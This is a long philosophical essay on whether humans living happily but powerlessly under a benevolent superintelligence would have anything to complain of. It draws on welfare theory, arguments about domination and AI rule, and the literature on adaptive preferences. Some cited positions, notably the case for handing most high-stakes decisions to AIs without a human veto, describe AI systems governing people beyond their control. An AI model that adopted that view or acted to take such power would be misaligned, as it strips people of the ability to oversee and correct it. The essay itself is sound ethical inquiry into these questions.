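# Contented wards: would happiness under a superintelligence's care make the arrangement acceptable?

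## What the question is and the terms it needs

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, warned that people might one day survive only as long as computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach (1970) reported the remark in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about an early mobile robot. Minsky had in mind machines that run a country's economy or defence, and he thought switching one off would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Darrach's article presents the loss of control as a catastrophe and life as a pet as the best possible outcome.

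Many pets live well. If machines kept people as we keep pets, and the people were healthy and happy, would anything be wrong? One answer is no, because people who are well cared for and do not mind their position have no complaint. The opposing answers draw on a literature much older than computers, about slaves who loved their masters and people who stop wanting what they cannot have.

Writers on AI still take the prospect seriously. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists among its possible futures a "benevolent dictator", an AI that governs people for their own benefit, and adds that keeping humans happy would probably take almost none of such a system's resources. Designers of AI systems meant to help people flourish already face a smaller version of the problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when such a system may resist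 what its user says they want for the user's longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

### The ward society

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Bostrom (2003) lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing, and corporations and the scientific community, which are too loosely integrated to count as intellects. Because its social skills would greatly exceed ours, a superintelligence in charge of people would understand very well what pleases them.

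A ward is someone who cannot dismiss the carer who runs their affairs, whether or not the care is good. A patient who can change doctors is not a ward, however much she relies on her doctor. Young children are wards of their parents until they grow up.

The arguments are easier to compare when applied to one case, a society of ten million people under a benevolent superintelligence. The people are healthy and have plenty to do, such as sailing, gardening, playing music and holding tournaments. In private life, they are free to choose their friends, partners and pastimes, and to say what they like. They cannot remove the superintelligence or change its rules. When surveyed, they rate their satisfaction with their lives at an average of 9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

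No country today does as well. In the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), Finland ranks first for the ninth year in a row, averaging 7.764. The comparison is rough because Gallup, which collects the data, words its question differently, asking people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best possible. An average can also hide very low scores. If nine million wards answered 10 and one million answered 0, the mean would still be 9, and the million would have an obvious complaint. So suppose that nearly everyone answers 8, 9 or 10.

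The society has two generations. First-generation wards grew up when people governed themselves, and they remember it. Born wards have known only the superintelligence's care. A ward from either generation may answer 9 on the survey, but only a first-generation ward is comparing two ways of living that she has tried.

### Three theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish welfare from other kinds of value. For example, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

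Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing about the machine. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. Hedonists can answer that this intuition itself helps people get pleasure, since those who pursue pleasure directly tend to find less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this example alone. In any case, the wards' boats and friends are real, so a person could refuse to plug in and still think that the wards live well.

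On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. This explains what the machine's user lacks, because she wanted to write a novel and has not written one. But people want many things that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and severe suffering if the craving is not met. An addict who takes it daily satisfies many desires and gains nothing by it. Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood is a problem for that reply. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay, though he has no conception of what the other lives would be like. He gets the life he prefers, yet it seems possible that he would have been better off outside.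 Born wards are in much the same position with respect to self-government.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge and friendship are common entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) gives the example of a passive but contented couch potato, who may enjoy his life and have what he wants but is not doing well on these theories. Critics find this élitist. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit a person only if she also wants or enjoys them. How well the wards are doing on an objective list theory depends nearly entirely on what the list contains. If it includes autonomy, meaning living one's own life with information and reflection, then the wards have a good deal of it in private but none over the rules they live under.

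The three theories can disagree about a single person. Suppose a first-generation ward spends her days cheerfully but still wishes that people made their own laws. A hedonist will count her life as excellent, apart from any pain the wish causes her. A desire theorist must count the frustrated wish as a loss, even if the ward seldom thinks about it. A born ward who has never formed the wish has no such loss, and only an objective list theorist could say that he is still missing something.

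### Pleasure, life satisfaction and preference satisfaction

The word "satisfied" covers several different things, and arguments about happy wards easily slide from one to another.

Pleasure concerns how experiences feel while they last. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of her life as a whole, which surveys measure by asking people to take everything into account and say how satisfied they are. Preference satisfaction differs from both because it need not involve a state of mind. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) explains that a preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, whatever she feels. If a ward wants her estranged brother to be well, and he is, her preference is satisfied even if she never hears of it. If she wants the town council to set the date of the harvest festival and believes that it does, but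 the superintelligence sets it, she is pleased even though her preference is unsatisfied.

Life satisfaction also differs from pleasure, since an artist may suffer a great deal and still affirm her life wholeheartedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness also describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied after his diagnosis because he now looks at his life with gratitude, though he thinks himself no better off. People must also decide how good a life has to be before they call it satisfactory, and their values may not settle this. The citizens of one country might report high satisfaction because they would accept anything short of agony.

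The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) distinguishes life evaluation from affect, meaning feelings and emotional states, and from eudaimonia, a sense that one's life is worthwhile and that one is competent and autonomous. It treats the three together as only one component of well-being, alongside others such as health, knowledge and safety.

The wards' score of 9 out of 10 measures life satisfaction. It does not measure how pleasant their days are or how many of their preferences are met. It does not even establish that they are content to be wards, since a woman could rate her life a 9 and withhold the last point because she lives under the superintelligence's care.

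### The argument in premises

In this report, welfarism is the view that an arrangement should be judged only by the welfare of those it affects. The case for the ward society, called the contentment reply, can now be set out step by step.

1. Well-cared-for wards would be satisfied.
2. Satisfaction constitutes welfare, or at least reliably shows it.
3. Only the welfare of those affected matters in judging the arrangement.
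4. So the arrangement is acceptable.

The argument works only if "satisfied" keeps one meaning throughout. If someone supports premise 1 with the survey and premise 2 with a desire theory, the word shifts from a judgement people make to a match between their wants and the world. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because it requires only that people do well. A welfarist who demands the best available arrangement would have to compare the wards with people who govern themselves and have the same medicine and wealth. A welfarist would also have to count the superintelligence's own welfare, if it had any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that leading theories of welfare, combined with a wide range of theories of mind, imply that some existing AI systems have welfare. To keep the case simple, we will assume that caring for the wards does not make the superintelligence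 worse off.

Premise 2 could mean that satisfaction makes the arrangement good, or that satisfaction is evidence that the arrangement is good for some other reason. On the first reading, a ward's satisfaction is equally valuable whether it comes from friendship, habit or a drug in the water. On the second, its source matters a great deal, just as testimony is weaker evidence if someone paid the witness.

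Economists have given the most detailed accounts of the evidential role, and these accounts concern preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them. They argue that preferences can still reliably indicate welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, develops this proposal as a way for economists to do without a theory of what welfare is. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, argues that the proposal requires people to have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, to be competent to judge what is good for them, and to aim at their own good when they choose. Someone who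 drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the condition about beliefs, so her choice is no evidence that the drink is good for her.

The wards' choices about sailing and music may well meet these conditions. Their choices reveal very little about what they think of the superintelligence, because they have no way to choose against it. Evidence of that has to come from what they say in surveys or conversation. Hersch argues that the reasoning that justifies using choices as evidence can also justify using satisfaction surveys, and that it gives no guidance when the two disagree.

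Critics of the contentment reply dispute different premises. Some deny premise 1 on the largely empirical ground that people need control over their lives to be satisfied. Premise 2 has the most opponents. Theorists of adaptive preference, which is preference shaped by the options a person has or believes they have, doubt that getting what one has learned to settle for shows that one is doing well. Others count only the satisfaction of preferences that survive full information, or consider what people are actually able to do and be instead of how satisfied they are. John Stuart Mill, who ranked a dissatisfied Socrates above a satisfied fool, also opposes premise 2. So do those who object that the superintelligence produced the satisfaction its defenders cite, though they dispute only the use of satisfaction as evidence.

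Some critics dispute premise 3 because they think servility is wrong however happy the servant is. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, also disputes it, holding that pets are dominated even when their owners are kind. These critics can accept everything the survey reports, and their objection would be the same if the wards' average rose from 9 to 10.

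## The case that contented wards have nothing to complain of

Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would make people unfree however kindly it treated them. He takes his idea of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions. This is domination even if the agent never interferes, just as a dog has the run of the house only because its owner allows it. Citizens can be free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but Sparrow thinks nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. People also could not look it in the eye as equals, which is Pettit's everyday test for the absence of domination. They would have a strong incentive to pander to it, and might live in fear that it would stop treating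 them kindly. Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider doing research that might produce such a machine, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

A welfarist can accept some of this. Fear and flattery make lives worse, and if the wards lived in fear, that would count against the arrangement. If they don't, the only remaining objection is that the superintelligence could interfere if it wanted to, and the welfarist will ask whose life that makes worse. A woman who sails in the morning and plays the cello with friends in the evening has the same day whether or not something could have stopped her. If nobody's life would go better without the superintelligence's power, the welfarist sees no victim and thinks it strange to condemn the arrangement.

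Two recent defences of a ruling AI reach similar conclusions by other routes.

### Luck's parallel with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, begins by putting Sparrow's argument into premises:

1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to live without a dominator.
3. If we should want to live without a dominator, we should prefer a world without a friendly superintelligence.
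4. So we should prefer a world without a friendly superintelligence.

He then replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God", without meaning the God of any particular religion. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of a being who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. In Swinburne's view, such a being would also be good, because it would know the best action and nothing irrational could sway it. The argument requires only that God be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the superintelligence. It does not require that God has ever intervened in the world.

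Luck argues that each of Sparrow's reasons also applies to God. If benevolence does not stop a superintelligence from dominating people, it does not stop God either. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove him if they disliked the result, and they could not look him in the eye as equals. Sparrow also doubts whether a machine built to be incapable of wanting to harm people would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

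So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God does not exist. Many people, including some nonbelievers, hope that he does, and Luck thinks they must reject one of the argument's premises.

The parallel with God will not persuade a reader who is willing to hope that there is no God. The two cases also differ because God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make a superintelligence good and then find out whether they had succeeded. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call Luck's approach highly problematic even if people understand how the superintelligence works, and worse if they do not. But doubts about whether the superintelligence is good do not help Sparrow much, because he says that domination by a good one would be bad too.

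Luck also gives a secular version of the parallel, which is harder to dismiss. It supposes a distant civilisation that could interfere in human affairs whenever it liked, but is so good that it would do so only when this was right. If such a civilisation exists, then on Sparrow's account it dominates us now. Luck finds it suspect to wish it didn't exist, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain from its absence. This is a good reason to doubt that the mere capacity to interfere is always bad. But the wards' position is different, because their superintelligence makes the rules they live under every day.

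### Two futures and optimal freedom

Luck gives up the first premise, that we should want to be free. He compares two futures. In one, people build a superintelligence that cannot act against their interests. Its technologies make them decadent, and to protect their luxury they decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In time they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is the same except that the superintelligence can act against human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attacks. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the superintelligence dominates humanity in it.

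He therefore revises the premise to say that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. The right kind of dominator would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to step in when that was right. Luck calls people in this position "optimally free". Preventing a wrong would not always justify stepping in, because the loss of freedom also counts. It would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

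Luck also uses parenting as an everyday example of acceptable domination. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that if parents lost the power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's choices, the children would lose more important things, including adequate care and intimacy. She concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as they can.

Luck's argument supports much less than the ward society. In the second future, the fate of the aliens justifies the superintelligence's power. The humans' contentment plays no part in that justification. They wanted their war and may well resent losing it, and Luck admits that the outcome is not better for them by their own interests at the time. A superintelligence that can stop a massacre also doesn't need to set the date of the harvest festival. By Luck's own standard, it should leave the festival to the wards if they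 can manage it without hurting anyone, because they could then safely have more freedom than they do.

The parenting analogy has a similar limit. Gheaus defends parents' unchecked power because she thinks children cannot get good care without it. If the wards could get the same medicine and wealth from a superintelligence they could dismiss, her reasoning would give them no reason to prefer one they could not dismiss. Children also outgrow their parents' authority. Luck notes that someone might argue that all humans are too immature to govern themselves, but says he is not arguing this.

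He says that building a friendly superintelligence may well be very bad, and he is not confident that it would be the right kind of dominator. He claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not be what made building it bad.

### Handing decisions to better judges

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further, arguing that AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because designers can aim at virtue and evolution did not, and that they could also be far more intelligent and decide far faster. He does not want humans to keep a veto, which he compares to letting a beginner veto the chess champion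 Magnus Carlsen's moves.

He sets six conditions for the handoff:

- There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, either from their behaviour when they had the chance to misbehave or from research into their inner workings.
- They must be good at philosophy and willing to hold moral views that people do not.
- They must remain open to changing their values, so that the handoff does not fix one set of values for ever.
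- Their preferences must be stable and consistent, as he thinks those of current systems are not.
- They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they are to make, and vastly more intelligent than people before they make most of them.
- They must have a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, and there should be a period in which people make the major decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

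If the handoff comes early, he would also like a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, by which humans could take power back.

The essay has three answers to the worry that all this would disenfranchise people. One appeals to digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and fears that humans left in charge would ignore their interests and perhaps cause suffering on a cosmic scale. He cites an estimate from Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the number too literally. He thinks giving these minds political rights would be one of the more promising ways to hand off power. They could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, and preventing that would require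 disenfranchising them.

Another answer is a compromise in which humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide what to do with the rest, since humans care little about most of the universe.

Finally, he argues that on several plausible moral views, what matters is how good decisions are, whoever makes them. Countries do not let children vote, and few people object. Nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, though he says he cannot discuss the literature in detail.

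Bentham's Bulldog argues mainly from the quality of the decisions and the number of beings they affect, and hardly at all from the wards' contentment. He expects people to oppose some of the most important decisions, such as those about wild animal suffering, which is one reason he doesn't want AIs merely to advise. He does think that people have reason to pursue what they would want if they were wiser, but that claim is about hypothetical wishes, not about how satisfied anyone is.

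Two of his three answers also defend something milder than wardship. If digital minds got the vote and humans kept theirs, each human would have almost no influence but the same standing as every other citizen, whereas a ward has no vote. Under the compromise, people would govern themselves at home. Sparrow would still complain that the AIs could overrun the solar system if they chose, but the day-to-day arrangement would little resemble the ward society.

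The essay's remaining claim is that only the quality of decisions matters, and its examples support this less well than they first appear to. Voters can dismiss their representatives. Children get the vote when they grow up. A patient who had no say in developing a drug can refuse to take it. In each case, people who leave a decision to others keep some control or will get it later. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that people need these safeguards because politicians, parents and doctors make mistakes and sometimes abuse their positions, and that a superintelligence that met his conditions would do so much less. This seems to me the best argument that wardship could be acceptable in itself. If the only point of a vote is to get better decisions, people who already get the best decisions lose nothing by not having a vote.

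A different argument appeals to numbers. If handing over power saved billions of digital minds from misery, that could easily outweigh the loss of a human's vote, but the human would still have lost something. Similarly, a city may be right to demolish a house to make room for a flood wall, but the owner can still ask for compensation.

### What wards would do all day

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers how people could live well in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose because AI does everything better. Even exercise and study would be unnecessary if machines could condition people's bodies while they slept and put knowledge directly into their brains. His account offers an alternative to the wards a critic might picture, who are bored or in a drugged haze.

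In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes several elements of a good life in such a world. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. He then adds what he calls the texture of experience, so that people enjoy contemplating something worthwhile, such as beauty or an important truth, instead of merely feeling good.

The wards would also have things to do. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole by hand, but she would not be playing golf, because using the clubs is part of the goal. People in a world of capable machines could likewise set themselves goals that rule out the machines' help, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. The wards' sailing races and tournaments are examples, and the superintelligence's ability to sail better takes nothing away from them.

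Some purposes would come from other people, and so would not be artificial. If your friend wants you to do something yourself, and you care about what she wants, no machine can do it for you. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a very good one, but the couple could be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it. Traditions can work the same way, since a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping them up. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, says that an AI could not do better than a child's drawing for its parents. Bostrom also expects people to notice subtler values, such as honouring their ancestors, once urgent needs no longer hide them, and he compares these values to stars, which are there in the daytime although we cannot see them.

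All this makes the contentment reply much stronger. A ward's life could include skill, friendship, beauty and obligations to people she loves, so it could count as good under most objective-list theories of well-being as well as under hedonism. Some people would still miss being useful. Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must actually produce something of value, which people in Bostrom's world could not do. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good. He also suggests that the richness of these lives might make up for any lack of meaning, but Hammerton objects that he does not explain how to weigh one against the other.

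However, a person can be unneeded without being a ward. A retired engineer who spends her days painting is no longer needed at work, but she still votes. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that his book sets aside the problems of alignment and governance. The premise in an earlier description of the book on his website is that we develop superintelligence safely and "govern it well", which suggests that people are in charge of the machines. His account therefore supports the claim that people whom nobody needs could live well, but it doesn't directly support the claim that they could do so without any say in how they are ruled.

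Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Bostrom barely touches on politics, which seems a plausible source of meaning even in a world without material problems. The review takes up his passing suggestion that climbing Everest could stay dangerous if there were zones where no machine would rescue anyone. Suppose a climber there falls into a crevasse, changes his mind and begs for help. People could argue for years about whether such zones should be legal, and in a self-governing society they would then have to decide, whereas in the ward society the superintelligence would decide. It could let the wards hold debates and elections for their own enjoyment, but if the results did not bind it, they would only be playing at politics.

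### Better than what?

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, came to find the idea of life as a pet comforting. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reports that he told a technology conference in Austin, Texas, that the thought of AI running everything had at first frightened him, but that he now expected robots to treat people much as people treat dogs, some hundreds of years from now. He expected them to be clever enough to know that they had to preserve nature, including humans, and to help us because we were the "gods originally". The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* quotes him as saying that people want to be "the family pet" and to have someone look after them all the time.

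Most of this is a prediction about how robots would behave, and it is not very secure, because people who want to preserve a species sometimes cull its members. Wozniak was also comparing life as a pet with something worse, being replaced by computers, which he said he no longer feared. Elon Musk used the same image as a warning when he said that a superintelligence would treat people like "pet Labradors".

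People who discuss AI online sometimes say more bluntly that a happy pet is better off than a dead human. They imagine that we know how to make an AI that cares about people enough to keep them as pets, but not one that cares about them in any better way. If the only options were death and life as a pet, I think nearly everyone should choose to be a pet. I also think they should choose the ward society over a cruel dictatorship. Sparrow can agree, since he makes allowances for special circumstances. Some people add that many of us already depend on others to survive, yet have valuable lives. That is true, but a disabled woman who needs help with everything can still have the right to change her carers.

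Luck imagines a flight on which the worst outcome is a crash that kills everyone, and the best is a hijacking that ends with everyone getting off safely after a traumatic few days. Boarding would be a bad idea whatever the odds, unless staying behind is worse. A passenger who is already in the air should hope for the hijacking, but she can still have a serious complaint against the hijackers.

So it matters a great deal whether humanity can still avoid coming under a superintelligence's care. Sparrow thinks we can still reconsider the research. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that in the long run AIs will probably make most important decisions whatever we do, because they will be so much more capable, and that the real choice is between better and worse handoffs. If he is right, lasting self-government is not an option, and kind treatment by a superintelligence might be the best that people can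 get. That would be a good reason to accept it, but it would not show that they had lost nothing.

A welfarist who thinks wardship is acceptable in itself has to say more, and can do so by changing the example. Suppose nobody on the plane is frightened or hurt. The hijackers fly everyone to a nicer island than the one they had booked, and the passengers have a wonderful time and are glad it happened. Some readers will still think the hijackers wronged them, while a welfarist will think they had a good holiday. Without the threat of a crash, the welfarist is relying entirely on the passengers' satisfaction and the claim that nothing else matters. First-generation wards resemble these passengers because they can compare the life they have with the one they had planned, whereas born wards never had another life in mind.

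## The contented slave and the theory of adaptive preferences

While Frederick Douglass was a slave in Maryland, people often asked him whether he had a kind master, and he could not remember ever saying no. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass*, Douglass (1845) explains that slaves could be punished for complaining. A Colonel Lloyd, who owned too many people to know them all by sight, once met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man did not recognise Lloyd and said no. A few weeks later Lloyd sold him to a Georgia trader as a punishment. Slaveholders also sent spies among their slaves to find out what they thought, so slaves almost always told strangers that they were contented.

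Douglass did not think his own answers were exactly lies, because he was judging his master by the standards of other slaveholders nearby. Slaves even fought over whose master was better. Lloyd's slaves boasted that he was the richest, and a neighbour's slaves boasted that theirs was the smartest. In the North, Douglass was astonished to meet people who took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness. In his experience, slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

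In the ward society, people can say what they like, and nobody suffers for giving a low score. In a real society of wards, someone would have to establish this before relying much on the survey.

In Baltimore, Douglass worked as a caulker, sealing the seams of ships. He found his own jobs, earned as much as nine dollars a week, and gave all of it to Hugh Auld, the master he lived with. Although he was more comfortable than before, he wanted his freedom more. He concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", who sees nothing inconsistent in slavery and feels that it is right. Hugh Auld had acted on much the same theory years earlier. As Douglass recalls, Auld stopped his wife from teaching the boy to read, partly because, he said, learning would make him "discontented and unhappy". Auld's brother Thomas later told Douglass to make no plans for the future,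 and promised to take care of him if he behaved.

Thomas Auld was offering something like wardship, and Douglass's experience suggests that comfortable wards with active minds would grow restless. But Douglass was thinking about a glaring injustice. He had earned the money, and Auld took it only because he had the power to. A ward who wonders why the superintelligence makes the rules may conclude that it makes better ones than people would. If she finds that a good reason, she could think about her situation and still be contented.

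### Mill's answer to the claim that women accept their position

People in Victorian England defended men's legal authority over women by saying that women accepted it and did not complain, an argument close to the contentment reply. Those who were starting to doubt this still asked what good freedom would do, and if it would do none, "why disturb their minds"? Mill gives several answers in *The Subjection of Women* (1869).

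Mill begins by denying that women accepted their position. Thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and he thought many more would have wanted it if nobody had taught them that such wishes were improper. Wives who complained of violence risked more of it, because the courts sent them back to the husbands who had hurt them. People under a long-established power also tend to complain first about its abuses and only later about the power itself. When Simon de Montfort summoned commoners to Parliament in the thirteenth century, they hoped for relief from arbitrary taxes and did not think of choosing the king's ministers. So people who don't demand self-government may still not be content to go without it. The wards have no abuses to complain about, so they might never take even the first step toward questioning the power itself.

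Mill then explains why many women accepted their position. Other masters wanted obedience and could get it through fear, but men also wanted affection, "not a forced slave but a willing one". So they brought girls up to believe that a good woman submits and lives for others. They also made sure that a woman could get money, pleasures and social standing only through a man. Mill compares men to people who keep one half of a tree in a steam bath and the other half in snow, and then suppose that it grew that way by itself.

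Mill is willing to let custom and general feeling count against him unless he can show that the judge "has been tampered with", which he thinks is easy to show. If people had tried several ways of organising society and found that men's rule worked best, its survival would be some evidence in its favour, but they had tried only one.

By this standard the wards' acceptance could count for more than that of Victorian wives, because humanity has tried self-government and the first generation of wards remembers it. Mill did not expect such people to choose a carer. Later in the book he asks what citizen of a free country would give up freedom in return for "good and skilful administration", and he thinks the sense of working out one's own destiny makes up for a good deal of bad government. He offers no evidence for this, and someone who had lived through a civil war or a famine might well answer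 differently.

### Shedding desires and winning favour

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. On that definition, a prisoner could become free by losing the wish to leave, and a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want only what he allowed. Berlin later found this absurd and corrected the definition in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). There he said that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to her, whether or not she wants to go through them. He allowed that learning to want only what one can get may make a person happier or more secure.

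Philip Pettit, whose account of domination Sparrow uses, extended the argument in a 2011 article, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*. Suppose all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. A prisoner might flatter him into leaving them open. If freedom required only that nobody interfere, the prisoner could make himself free by flattery. Pettit finds this as absurd as becoming free by giving up a desire. He concludes that people are free only if nobody has the doorkeeper's power over them.

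Berlin's argument applies to lawmaking, which the wards are not allowed to do. They do not become free to make laws by ceasing to want to. Pettit's argument applies to sailing, friendship and everything else the superintelligence permits but could forbid.

Pettit's argument is easier to resist than Berlin's. Giving up a desire leaves the door shut, but flattering the doorkeeper opens it. So it makes sense to say that the flatterer has gained some freedom, although he could easily lose it. A welfarist can accept both arguments, because they are about freedom. She can agree that the wards are unfree and ask why this matters if, as Berlin allowed, people in their position may be happier for wanting less.

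### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster introduced much of the vocabulary now used to study these changes. In the fable behind the title, a fox wants some grapes, finds he cannot reach them, and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when, like the fox, a person wants something, cannot have it, and comes to think less of it through a process she neither controls nor notices. He thinks such preferences are a poor basis for social decisions because the person did not form them autonomously.

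Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from desires formed in three other ways. The first is through learning and experience, which tend to produce lasting changes. Someone who gets sick when she tries sailing will probably not want to sail again. Adaptive preferences reverse easily, as when a person prefers the city while living there and the country after moving to it. The second is through what Elster calls character planning, in which a person deliberately sets out to change her own desires, as the Stoics did. The third is through manipulation by someone else.

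Suppose a first-generation ward who used to campaign in elections now says that politics was a waste of time. If the superintelligence announced binding elections for next month and she immediately started campaigning again, her indifference would look like sour grapes. If she ignored the elections, she might really have learned that she prefers a life without politics. Nobody can hold such elections while she remains a ward, so we can't find out which is true.

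Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too many changes in preference. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish without deciding to, and are probably better off. Nussbaum gave up her own wish to be the best opera singer in the world. Such changes have the same structure as the fox's, but there is usually nothing wrong with them. Elster was mainly interested in cases such as feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality or material comfort. Nussbaum argues that he cannot separate these cases from the would-be opera singer's without saying that people have a right to some goods, such as equality, and not to others, such as being a great soprano.

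### Sen's widows and Nussbaum's labourers

The economist Amartya Sen is concerned with people who may never have wanted what they lack. His best-known evidence, which Nussbaum reports, is a 1944 health survey of widows and widowers living near Calcutta, conducted by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health just after a famine in Bengal. Of the widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two answers. Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly off in nutrition and health. Sen concludes that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction than their condition warrants, and that utilitarians who add up satisfaction build this distortion into their results.

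The figures are striking, although Sen relies on what was generally true of widows, not on medical examinations of the women who answered. The figures also concern health, and a widow who said she was well because she expected little of her body might still have been miserable about her life.

Nussbaum describes Jayamma and Vasanti, two women she came to know in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not complain, because she thought this was how things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were bad, but saw them as something wives had to put up with, not as a violation of her rights. She eventually left him and now helps other women report violence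 to the police.

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met women who were severely malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they were much less satisfied, and they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. But they were pleased with the changes in their lives and would not have gone back. A survey of life satisfaction might have made the programme look like a failure.

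In Nussbaum's view, these women had to learn two things, that their situation was bad and that they had a right to a better one. Vasanti already knew that her situation was bad. A born ward might come to believe only the second. She could think she had a right to a vote while agreeing that her life was going splendidly.

### Two defences of adapting

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks none of this refutes the view that a life goes well when the person gets what she prefers. She argues that Nussbaum's subjects are making the best of bad options and would take something better if they knew about it and could get it, so they do not prefer their conditions to better ones. Jayamma did not ask for equal pay, but it is hard to believe she would have turned it down. A preference theorist can therefore say that Jayamma is badly off because she is not living the life she would choose.

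Baber adds that some deprived people acquire a taste for their conditions, and that satisfying the taste usually makes them better off than frustrating it. If they are still badly off, it is because they cannot get something they too would find more desirable. For example, taking away the cheap food a poor man has come to love would not make him any richer.

This is a good defence of preference theories, but it weakens the contentment reply. Baber can count Jayamma as badly off only because being resigned to something is different from preferring it. By the same reasoning, the wards' average of 9 does not show that they prefer wardship to self-government. We would need to know which they would choose if they had both options. If they would choose wardship, Baber's argument gives us no reason to think they are badly off.

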